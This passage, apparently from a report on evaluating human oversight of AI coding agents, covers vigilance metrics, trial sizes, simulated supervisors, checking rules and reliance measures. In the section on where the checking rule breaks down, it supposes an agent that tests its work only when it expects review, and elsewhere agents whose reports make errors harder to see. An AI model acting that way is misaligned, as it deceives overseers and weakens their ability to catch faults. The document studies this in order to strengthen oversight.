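| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or don't get longer for complex work | Practice, a clearer display, automated tests that replace manual ones |
| Rate of disagreement | The supervisor rejects less and less | A better agent, easier tasks, clearer instructions from the supervisor |
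| Requests for evidence | The supervisor stops asking questions when more is at stake | The agent supplies the evidence unasked, or the supervisor runs the tests personally |
| Self-report | The supervisor reports checking less carefully | Modesty, a bad day, or a new awareness of how much there is to check |

Review time is easy to log but hard to interpret. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people verify the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A firm would therefore have been wrong to treat their speed as a sign of carelessness or their confidence as a sign of better checking. Long reviews don't guarantee careful checking either, since a tired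 person may read slowly.

The rate of disagreement depends on both the supervisor's behaviour and the agent's. Suppose an agent gets 20% of changes wrong, and its supervisor catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The supervisor then rejects 24% of all changes. If the supervisor becomes reluctant to reject changes, catching 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejecting 3% of the sound ones, the rate falls to about 14%. It falls by about the same amount if the supervisor doesn't change but the agent improves until only 6% of its changes are wrong. The log shows about the same rate of disagreement in both cases, although far more errors get through in the first.

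When a supervisor stops asking for evidence only on risky work, the change is harder to attribute to familiarity with the system, which would presumably reduce questions about all work. The evaluator still needs an independent rating of the stakes, and the same pattern would appear if the agent had learned to attach test results to its riskiest changes, so the supervisor no longer needs to ask.

Self-report has been the worst measure of vigilance so far. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people were often highly confident about work in which they had missed a defect. Self-report may still help show why someone stopped checking.

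These signals are most useful for deciding where to plant errors. For instance, if reviews of database changes have become much shorter, an evaluator could plant a few faults in those changes to check whether reviewers are also catching fewer of them than before. Firms also have to weigh the objection that such records are a form of workplace surveillance.

### Attributing the change to the agent

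An evaluator can isolate an agent's effect on the catch rate by randomly assigning supervisors to work with that agent, with a reference agent, or without an agent.

All three groups take the same test before and after the trial, reviewing a set of sound and faulty changes that came from neither agent. Suppose each group catches 65% of the faults on the first test. After two weeks, the group without an agent catches 63%, the group with the reference agent 60%, and the group with the tested agent 45%. The tested agent has lowered its supervisors' detection rate by 15 percentage points relative to the reference agent and 18 relative to no agent. The two-point drop in the group without an agent must have another cause, such as boredom with the test.

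The common test shows whether the supervisors themselves have changed. It can miss effects that last only while they work with the agent, such as those of a misleading summary, so the evaluator should also plant errors in the agents' own output. But catch rates for these errors don't isolate changes in the supervisors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that successful monitoring depends on the quality of the available clues as well as on the person's ability to interpret them. If supervisors catch fewer errors in one agent's output, they may have become less vigilant, or that agent's reports may make errors harder to see. A firm would want to know about either, but only in the second case would supervisors recover as soon as they switched to a clearer agent.

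Several other differences between the groups could distort the comparison:

- **Practice.** People improve with repetition. Half of each group should take version A of the test first and version B afterwards, and the other half the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the versions cancels out.
- **Workload.** Supervisors in each group should have the same other duties and run the same number of agents at once. At airport checkpoints, screeners' catch rate began to fall after only ten minutes when they were busy, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research.
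- **Interface.** If one agent shows changes side by side and the other shows a wall of text, the trial compares displays as much as agents. A developer studying the model should use the same display for both, while a buyer may prefer to test each product as sold.

If an agent wears its supervisors down by producing twice as many changes as another agent, giving both groups of supervisors the same number to review removes the effect being measured. It would be better to fix the working hours, let each agent produce what it normally would, and report how much each supervisor had to review.

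Retesting supervisors the next morning, and again a month after they stop using the agent, helps distinguish tiredness from a loss of skill or a lasting habit of light checking. Each retest needs new errors of similar difficulty, because people remember the old ones.

So far, testing overseers has been proposed more often than done. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss how regulators might enforce the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. One option is a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Another is to measure whether overseers detect a system's errors while monitoring it for a set time, or to run experiments that compare oversight designs. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that such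 studies are expensive, need specialist staff and may not carry over from one setting to another. A checklist is much cheaper, but every supervisor in the example above could pass it, including those whose catch rate had fallen to 45%.

### How many errors and how many people

Consider the difference between 60% and 45% in that example. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If every planted error is an independent observation, the number needed in each group is:

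*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and 5% standards. With catch rates of 0.60 and 0.45, the formula gives about 170 planted errors per group.

In practice, one person's results resemble each other, because a careful supervisor tends to catch most errors and a careless one few. Each additional error from the same person therefore provides less new information. To allow for this, the evaluator multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same person. With five errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so each group needs about 306 errors and some 61 people. The table shows the trade-off:

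| Planted errors per person | Errors per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 306 | 61 |
| 20 | 816 | 41 |

Planting five errors per person instead of one reduces the number of people needed by more than a hundred per group. Increasing from five errors to twenty reduces it by only another twenty people, and would inflate the catch rate by making faults less rare. At this correlation, each group needs at least 34 people, however many errors each person reviews.

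The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and it may be too high. If 100 projected threats give a reliability of 0.7, as in the early airport data, the correlation between two results from the same screener is about 0.02. At that correlation, 37 people per group would be enough. But the airport had selected, trained and certified its screeners to a common standard, and a mixed group of programmers probably varies more. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the correlation.

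Smaller effects require many more planted errors to detect. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, each group would need about 385 independent errors, or 138 people with five errors each. Anthropic gave 1,053 testers one planted command each. If it had split them into two groups to compare two agents, it could have detected a difference of about six percentage points, given the catch rate it found.

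The evaluator also needs enough sound outputs to measure false alarms. Detecting a drop in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 3% takes about 190 independent sound outputs per group. If each of the 61 people in a group reviews 45 sound changes along with the five faulty ones, the group provides the equivalent of about 280 independent outputs, assuming the same correlation. Measuring false alarms therefore adds little work to the trial beyond vetting those changes.

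The calculation treats all planted errors as equally hard to catch. Some are far harder than others, so both groups should review the same ones. Even then, the result may not hold for errors unlike those in the set.

These numbers are for comparing group averages, so a firm can use a trial of this size to choose between agents, but not to decide which staff should lose the right to approve changes.

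### Whether simulated supervisors can replace people

Recruiting 122 professionals for two groups is slow, but language models can play the user cheaply, and developers already test customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked how realistic these simulators are by having 451 people and 31 simulators interact with the same agent on the same 165 tasks.

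The simulators were too easy to work with. They gave more information at the start than people did, pushed back less when something went wrong, and were more polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded in about 64% of tasks with people and in up to 78% with simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models did not reliably make better simulators, and in a small test, telling one model to behave more like the human participants lowered its score from 71 to 65.

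*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations understated an agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were also poorer substitutes for some groups of people than for others. An evaluator therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

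Results about customers may not apply to supervisors, and Zhou and colleagues caution that theirs may not extend to coding. A simulated supervisor also has to get tired, which Kulveit and colleagues conceded that simulated users do not. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on how well they follow their instructions, not on how human they seem. That standard is reasonable for a simulated customer, but a simulated supervisor told to check every change should eventually stop doing so, as people do.

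In the study by Chen and colleagues, language models acting as supervisors erred mostly by raising false alarms, whereas people in the older automation experiments mostly let faults through. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. For each faulty recommendation, the models were also given a customer review that exposed the fault, and they caught more than 99% of these recommendations. When the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how an assistant had checked them, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%.

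Chen and colleagues had no human participants, so people might also have found these faults easy to detect. But the result depended heavily on the reviewing model. The most detailed accounts raised one model's false-alarm rate from 58% to 96% and another's only from 22% to 30%. If an evaluator used simulated supervisors, the choice of model could affect the scores more than the difference between the agents under test.

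A developer could program a simulated supervisor to get tired, for instance by making it skip more changes after each hour. The trial would then reproduce the rate of decline the developer chose. It could show how many errors would go uncaught if attention faded at that rate, but not whether a particular agent makes attention fade.

Simulated supervisors are still useful for preparing a trial, because they can reveal planted errors that are too obvious, supposedly sound changes that contain real bugs, and faults in the recording software. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues would use simulators first and people later. They add that people should repeat some of the same tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. For vigilance, a developer could use the simulated stage to discard agents whose reports hide errors that even a tireless reader can't find. The remaining agents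 would still need a trial with people, in the numbers calculated above.

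## Telling justified trust from complacency

An agent that becomes more reliable needs less checking, so a fall in checking alone can't count against it. An evaluator has to work out how much checking the agent's output needed and compare that with how much the supervisors did.

### Complacent compared with what?

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to research on automation complacency. They argued that a person is complacent only if they look at a system less often than is optimal, so nobody can prove complacency without knowing the optimal rate. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because someone watching several things will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, however well they divide their attention. Moray and Inagaki also objected to blaming the operator for such behaviour, which "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*,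 an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

The objection applies to the 1993 cockpit experiment, which didn't establish how much a missed fault mattered compared with worse tracking or fuel management.

The idea of an optimal rate comes from John Senders, who in the 1960s studied how people watch instruments. He borrowed a theorem from signal processing. If the fastest part of a signal repeats *W* times a second, an observer needs at least 2*W* samples a second to reconstruct the signal. A person watching a dial should therefore look at it at least 2*W* times a second.

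*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The faster a pointer moved, the more often they looked at it, and the increase was close to what the theorem predicts. In later experiments with six dials, how often people looked rose much less with pointer speed. The line Senders fitted to those results implies that people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires, and at the fastest half as often.

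Even so, those people may not have neglected the fastest dial. Someone who can see how fast a pointer is moving, as well as where it is, needs only *W* looks a second. By that standard, they looked at the fastest dial almost exactly as often as needed. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, notes that an optimal rate is very difficult to define rigorously for people who supervise automated systems. The standard can differ by a factor of two even for a dial in a laboratory, and agreeing on one for a coding agent will be harder still.

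Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker. The students' average behaviour closely resembled Senders's results, but whether they looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed rather than on a regular schedule. A count of looks wouldn't have shown this, just as a count of opened files doesn't show whether a reviewer opened the risky ones.

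An agent's output has no *W*, so a supervisor can't use the theorem to decide how often to check it. A model by Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues also describe, is easier to adapt. It assumes that looking at one instrument delays looking at the others. The best instrument to look at next is the one with the greatest risk, which depends on how likely its pointer is to cross the limit and how serious that would be. Supervisors of agents can compare likelihood and seriousness in the same way.

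### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an output contains an error, *L* the loss if the error takes effect, *d* the chance that a check catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check, the supervisor pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from errors that the check misses. Checking is worthwhile if the total is lower with the check:

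*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and measure losses in minutes of staff time:

| Error rate | Loss per uncaught error | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 100 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
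| 2% | 1,000 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

When the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the supervisor should stop checking the ordinary changes but keep checking those where an error would do ten times as much harm. The cost *c* should also include the time the supervisor wastes by rejecting sound work.

What an evaluation should score is the gap between the checking that this rule warrants and the checking that took place, separately for each level of stakes. Imagine that the improved agent makes 100 changes a day. Ninety are routine, with a loss of 100 minutes per error, and ten affect payments, with a loss of 1,000. The next table compares four supervisors:

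| Changes the supervisor checks | Time spent checking | Expected loss from uncaught errors | Total | Excess over the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 minutes | 76 minutes | 276 minutes | 36 minutes |
| The 10 payment changes | 20 minutes | 220 minutes | 240 minutes | 0 |
| 10 routine changes | 20 minutes | 364 minutes | 384 minutes | 144 minutes |
| None | 0 | 380 minutes | 380 minutes | 140 minutes |

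Two of these supervisors check 10% of the changes, but one follows the best policy and the other does slightly worse than someone who checks nothing. The checking entry in the proposed report can't distinguish them because it is the overall share of outputs checked.

The rule also makes the catch rate harder to interpret. When the agent's error rate was 5%, a supervisor who checked everything caught 80% of its errors. The supervisor who now checks only payment changes catches about 8%, and the expected number of uncaught errors rises from 1 to 1.84 a day. Yet the total time lost falls from 390 minutes to 240, because the additional uncaught errors are minor. An evaluator who saw only the overall catch rate would wrongly conclude that vigilance had collapsed. The evaluator should instead measure the catch rate on outputs that were worth checking, or give all supervisors the same test, in which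 they know they have to review everything.

A supervisor can use more than an agent's average error rate to estimate *p*. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues suggest that over-reliance is often a failure to combine a system's output with how common something was to begin with. They recommend using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose 5% of an agent's routine changes are faulty, and the agent attaches a warning to 60% of its faulty changes and 10% of its sound ones. The chance that a change is faulty is then 24% if it has a warning and 2.3% if it doesn't. Checking a change with a warning saves about 19 minutes on average, while checking one without saves 1.8 minutes, slightly less than the check takes. A supervisor would therefore be right to read only the changes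 with warnings and skip the other seven in eight.

Two agents are easier to compare if they do the same work and make errors equally often. Agents A and B in the opening example were equally reliable, so reliability can't explain why B's supervisor checked less. At their 20% error rate, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth spending up to 16 minutes on, even for a routine change.

But an agent could also lower the warranted amount of checking by making its work harder to check. If its changes were so tangled that each took 20 minutes to review, even a payment change with a 2% error rate would no longer be worth checking. A supervisor who checked nothing would then have no gap, although the firm would lose 380 minutes a day instead of 240. The evaluator should therefore record *c* and *d* for each agent and report the total cost next to the gap. This fits Moray and Inagaki's point that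 the system's design may be at fault.

Wright and colleagues ran experiments with a software agent that was right about 66% of the time. Participants in the first experiment had no information of their own about the routes it suggested. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people who accept an agent's advice too readily are complacent or realise that they know too little to overrule it. If they know too little, *d* is small, and further checking wouldn't help much until they have better information.

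### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the supervisor knows the agent's error rate, but learning a new agent's rate takes many checks. In the example, checking routine changes stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 2.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a supervisor who catches 80% of errors would need about 150 checks in a row without finding an error. For payment changes, where the threshold is 0.25%, the supervisor would need about 1,500. A supervisor who relaxes after 20 good payment changes has little evidence that the error rate is low enough, even if the agent later turns out to be excellent.

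The error rate can also change, such as when a developer updates the model. If a supervisor has stopped checking routine changes and the error rate for those changes jumps from 2% to 10%, each skipped check loses six minutes on average, or nine hours a day across the 90 changes. A random audit of five changes a day would typically catch the first of the new errors within two or three days. While the agent is still reliable, the five checks take only two minutes a day more than they save. Some checking that looks wasteful under the simple rule is therefore worthwhile as protection against a rise in errors, and an evaluator shouldn't count it as excessive.

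The problem is harder if errors depend on whether anyone checks. Suppose an agent tests its code thoroughly when it expects a review and skips the tests otherwise, so that its error rate is 2% with regular checks and 8% without. Under the rule, the supervisor should stop checking routine changes when the rate is 2% and start again when it reaches 8%, so neither policy is stable. Game theorists call this the inspection game, and the usual solution is to check at random, so that the inspected party can't predict which items will be checked.

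Checking can have other delayed benefits. An agent that keeps notes on its supervisor's corrections may repeat an error that nobody corrects, so one catch can prevent several losses. Reviewing also gives supervisors practice, and *d* may decline if they stop. Both are reasons to check somewhat more than the formula implies, though it is hard to say how much more. Where no answer can be shown to be correct, as with the analysts' choices in the coin-flip study, there is no error rate to put into the formula.

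### Calibrated trust

Supervisors rarely know the true error rate, so they act on a belief about it. In *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited 2004 review, Lee and See defined calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as accepting work that needs a check, and too little leads to disuse, such as redoing work that was fine. Agent B's supervisor, for example, overtrusted it by 15 points.

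Lee and See added that trust should distinguish between situations as well as being right on average. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). A researcher who delegates equally many tasks of each kind and expects 52% of each to succeed is right on average, but will check the monitoring too much and the code too little. An evaluator should therefore ask supervisors to estimate the success rate for each kind of task separately.

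Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that matching overall reliance to overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 changes right and its supervisor accepts exactly 80, chosen at random. On average, the supervisor will accept 16 of the 20 faulty changes and reject 16 of the 80 sound ones. The amount of reliance looks ideal, but the supervisor does nothing to improve the work.

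Beliefs also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI more did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report more. This was a correlation, so it is unclear whether using the evidence made people more sceptical or whether they used it because they were already sceptical.

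To calibrate their trust, supervisors need to see some errors. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, compares calibration to assessing a new colleague, whose skills remain uncertain after a quick look at their résumé. In two experiments with 526 and 529 people using recommendation systems, people could come to trust the system too much because of features that designers often add to increase trust, such as explanations and control over the system. Less reliable recommendations reduced this effect. Making an agent worse is a wasteful way to teach its supervisor about its limits, and showing the supervisor the agent's past failures would be a less wasteful option to test.

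### Correct switching and correct holding

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures what people do with advice instead of how much they trust it. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Without the initial decision, an evaluator can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or only confirmed what they already thought.

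Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because they don't reveal whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held to their own answer.

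As an example, suppose two programmers each judge whether 100 code changes are safe to release, and then see an agent's verdict. Each disagrees with the agent about 40 changes, and the agent is right about 25 of them:

| | Programmer 1 | Programmer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the agent was right | 20 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Held when the agent was wrong | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 100% |
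| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 47% |
| Correct final decisions in the 40 disputes | 32 | 32 |

The programmers do equally well, but programmer 2 depends much more on the agent. If the agent got worse and was right in only 15 of 40 disputes, and both ratios stayed the same, programmer 1 would still get 32 right and programmer 2 would get about 27.

A design change can improve one ratio while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were very wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease. Researchers who measured only how often people accepted correct advice would have recommended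 the examples without seeing the drop in self-reliance.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these outcomes. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, when a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, one scheme calls it "correct AI reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Evaluators should publish the counts behind their ratios so that readers can compare studies that use different labels.

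The method fits AI advisers better than AI agents, because a programmer who writes a repair before seeing the agent's version loses most of the benefit of delegating. To limit that loss, an evaluator could ask for an initial decision only on a random sample of tasks, or only about a narrow question, such as which file contains the bug. As with the weight of advice, asking people for their view first may also make them more independent than they are at work. The ratios are imprecise when there are few disagreements. With 15 cases, a self-reliance of 80% is typically off by about ten percentage points by chance.

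### Deferring too often, or in the wrong cases

The ratios describe a supervisor's mistakes but don't fully explain them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. But experimenters often find that most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance under that definition.

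Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's result with three others:

- The **baseline** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and always following the person's initial judgement.
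- The **benchmark** is the result of an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the information available.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best result that the ideal decision-maker could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The reliance loss is the difference between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the difference between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual result, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could gain.

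The two programmers illustrate the difference. If a sufficiently careful reader could settle every dispute from the code, the benchmark is 40 correct decisions. Always following the agent gives the baseline of 25.

| | Programmer 1 | Programmer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which the programmer followed the agent | 23 | 33 |
| Constrained benchmark | 38 | 32 |
| Actual result | 32 | 32 |
| Reliance loss | 2 of 15 (13%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
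| Discrimination loss | 6 of 15 (40%) | 0 |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the agent 25 times. Programmer 1 follows it about as many times, but often in the wrong disputes. Programmer 2 is right every time they overrule the agent but does it too rarely.

The remedies differ too. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone with a false belief about the AI's accuracy may need to see its track record, which could help programmer 2. Someone who knows how accurate it is but misjudges individual cases may need a clearer display or a stronger incentive to process the evidence, which could help programmer 1. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

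The framework also measures losses by what is at stake. If a person and an AI are equally likely to be right, following the wrong one is hardly a mistake and gets little weight. But the benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information without spending any time on it, which a real supervisor can't do. A supervisor who sensibly skips a 20-minute check that would save only two minutes will therefore show a loss. An evaluator could correct for this by subtracting the time spent checking from both the benchmark and the supervisor's result.

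### Making checks cheaper, or making people think first

If people check less when checking takes more effort than it saves, making checks easier should help. Explanations, which could make checking easier, have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Explanations improved people's reliance in three, worsened it in three and had no effect in four.

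Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggested a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and that many explanations don't make an answer easier to verify. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, which took real effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. In easier mazes, where checking already took little effort, the explanations made little difference. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

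These results match the checking rule well. An easier explanation lowers *c*, and a larger bonus raises *L*. The results suggest that some of what looks like complacency is a response to effort and incentives that a designer can change. They show that people adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check the optimal amount. A maze has a definite answer that anyone can verify by tracing a path, which is rarely true of a large code change. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, a bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because only the most accurate tenth could win it and checking any one figure was worth very little.

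Experts and beginners need different explanations, which may also be due to how much time an explanation saves them. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. An explanation may therefore save them no time.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, which the researchers called cognitive forcing, led people to accept wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the same design might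 do little for some supervisors.

A developer who chose between designs by user satisfaction would probably reject the ones that work. But users' complaints may be reasonable, because cognitive forcing adds effort to every decision, including those that don't need it. Mikhaylova and colleagues add that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can make them rely on it too little.

Newer experiments give more reason to be cautious about explanations, although they use different tasks and so are not direct replications. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of cases in which people relied on an AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due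 to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people catch errors, which is what a supervisor most needs, though the uncertainty allows for a modest effect in either direction.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes that an AI should offer supporting explanations when the user's trust is low, rather than every time. This is meant to keep people from rejecting good advice without encouraging those who already trust the AI to accept bad advice.

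A firm could also use the checking rule to decide when to use cognitive forcing. Suppose that asking supervisors for their own judgement first takes five extra minutes and raises the chance of catching an error from 40% to 80%. With an error rate of 2%, this step would save an average of eight minutes per payment change but less than one minute per routine change. The firm should therefore require it only for payments, and an evaluator shouldn't penalise the agent when supervisors approve routine changes more quickly.

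## Combining task results and vigilance in one evaluation

Suppose a firm knows how many harmful errors each of four agents makes in 1,000 actions and, from planted errors, what share of them each agent's supervisor catches. To choose an agent, the firm has to decide how far good work can make up for poor supervision. It could compare the figures side by side, require a minimum catch rate, score each agent by its lower figure, or estimate how many errors will get past the supervisor. These methods can rank the same agents very differently:

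| Agent | Harmful errors | Actions without one | Catch rate | Meets a 50% minimum? | Lower figure | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 98% | 60% | Yes | 60% | 8 |
| B | 10 | 99% | 15% | No | 15% | 8.5 |
| C | 2 | 99.8% | 0% | No | 0% | 2 |
| D | 100 | 90% | 95% | Yes | 90% | 5 |

These agents are unrelated to the two coding agents that a firm tried for a week. Agent C ranks first if the firm counts the errors that take effect, and last if it uses the lower figure.

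### Side by side, a minimum, or the lower figure

Separate figures suit buyers with different needs. A firm whose software already blocks destructive commands might accept C's inattentive supervisor, while a hospital might not. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose scoring agents on technical performance, effect on users, stability over time and fit with the setting. But they stress that each of these affects the others, and separate figures don't show those interactions. A reader can see that B's task result is one point better than A's and that its supervisor's catch rate is 45 points worse, but not that the two differences almost cancel out.

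Publishing more figures also increases the risk of a false finding. If an evaluator tests four independent entries that don't really differ, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, recommend using the smallest set of measures likely to show a difference.

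A minimum catch rate rewards developers for reaching the threshold but not for exceeding it. It suits release decisions because good task performance, however high, can't make up for falling short. The right threshold is hard to choose because it depends on how many errors the agent makes. If a firm can tolerate *U* uncaught errors and the agent makes *e*, the supervisor must catch at least 1 − *U*/*e* of them. If *U* is eight, the minimum is 20% for an agent that makes ten errors, 60% for one that makes 20, and 92% for one that makes 100. A single minimum of 50% would be too strict for the first agent and too lenient for the other two. It would also exclude C, although C's errors do the least damage.

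Scoring by the lower figure rewards a developer for improving whichever result is worse. B's developer would gain nothing from removing more errors until the supervisor caught more of the remaining ones. But the two figures are on different scales. Most agents fit for use will avoid harmful errors in well over 90% of actions, so the catch rate will usually be the lower figure, and reducing the agent's own error rate won't count. D gets the best score even though its supervisor has to stop 95 errors. C gets zero, even if its supervisor had good reason to check less.

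### Counting the errors that take effect

The number of errors that take effect is *e*(1 − *h*), where *e* is the number of harmful errors and *h* is the catch rate. For A this is 20 × 0.40 = 8, and for B it is 10 × 0.85 = 8.5. B makes half as many errors as A, but its supervisor misses more than twice as large a share of them, so the firm suffers no less harm.

The two agents break even when:

*e*ₐ(1 − *h*ₐ) = *e*ᵦ(1 − *h*ᵦ)

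Here ₐ stands for agent A and ᵦ for agent B. Solving for B's catch rate gives:

*h*ᵦ = 1 − (*e*ₐ/*e*ᵦ)(1 − *h*ₐ) = 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 20%

Halving the errors brings no benefit if the share that the supervisor misses doubles. This effect is limited because the supervisor can at most miss every error. Any agent that makes fewer than eight errors will therefore do less harm than A on the same work, even if nobody is watching.

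The difference between 8 and 8.5 is also too small to mean anything. Even if an evaluator measured each catch rate with 100 planted errors, chance would typically move the difference between the two counts of caught errors by more than three.

B's catch rate could be low even if its supervisor is as watchful as A's. A's supervisor catches 12 of A's 20 errors and misses eight. Suppose B makes the same errors except for ten of the 12 that were caught. An equally watchful supervisor would then catch two of B's ten errors, or 20%, and miss the same eight. B would have spared its supervisor some work without preventing any harm. An evaluator can distinguish this from a loss of vigilance by giving both agents' supervisors the same test.

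### When lower vigilance carries over

If B's supervisor really has become less watchful, they may also miss more errors in other work. Suppose B starts an unfamiliar task and makes 20 errors in the next 1,000 actions, before the supervisor's vigilance recovers. At a catch rate of 15%, 17 of those errors take effect, compared with eight if the supervisor still caught 60%. The loss of vigilance therefore results in nine additional errors taking effect, although the two agents differed by only half an error in the trial.

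The trial's error count can't reveal this cost, because B made few errors at the time for its supervisor to miss. An evaluator needs a separate term for lasting change:

lasting harm = Σ *e*ₜ(*r*ₜ − *b*ₜ)

The sum runs over batches of work done after the trial, so it doesn't count the trial's errors twice. In batch *t*, *e*ₜ is the number of errors, *r*ₜ is the catch rate of supervisors who previously used the reference agent, and *b*ₜ is the catch rate of those who used B.

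For example, suppose each later batch contains 20 errors and A's supervisor keeps catching 60% of them. B's supervisor catches 15% in the first batch, then 30%, 45% and 60%. B's supervisor therefore misses nine, six, three and zero more errors than A's, or 18 in all, which is more than twice the number B let through during the trial. But if B's supervisor caught fewer errors only because the remaining ones were hard to see, their catch rate would return to about 60% as soon as ordinary errors reappeared, and there would be no lasting harm.

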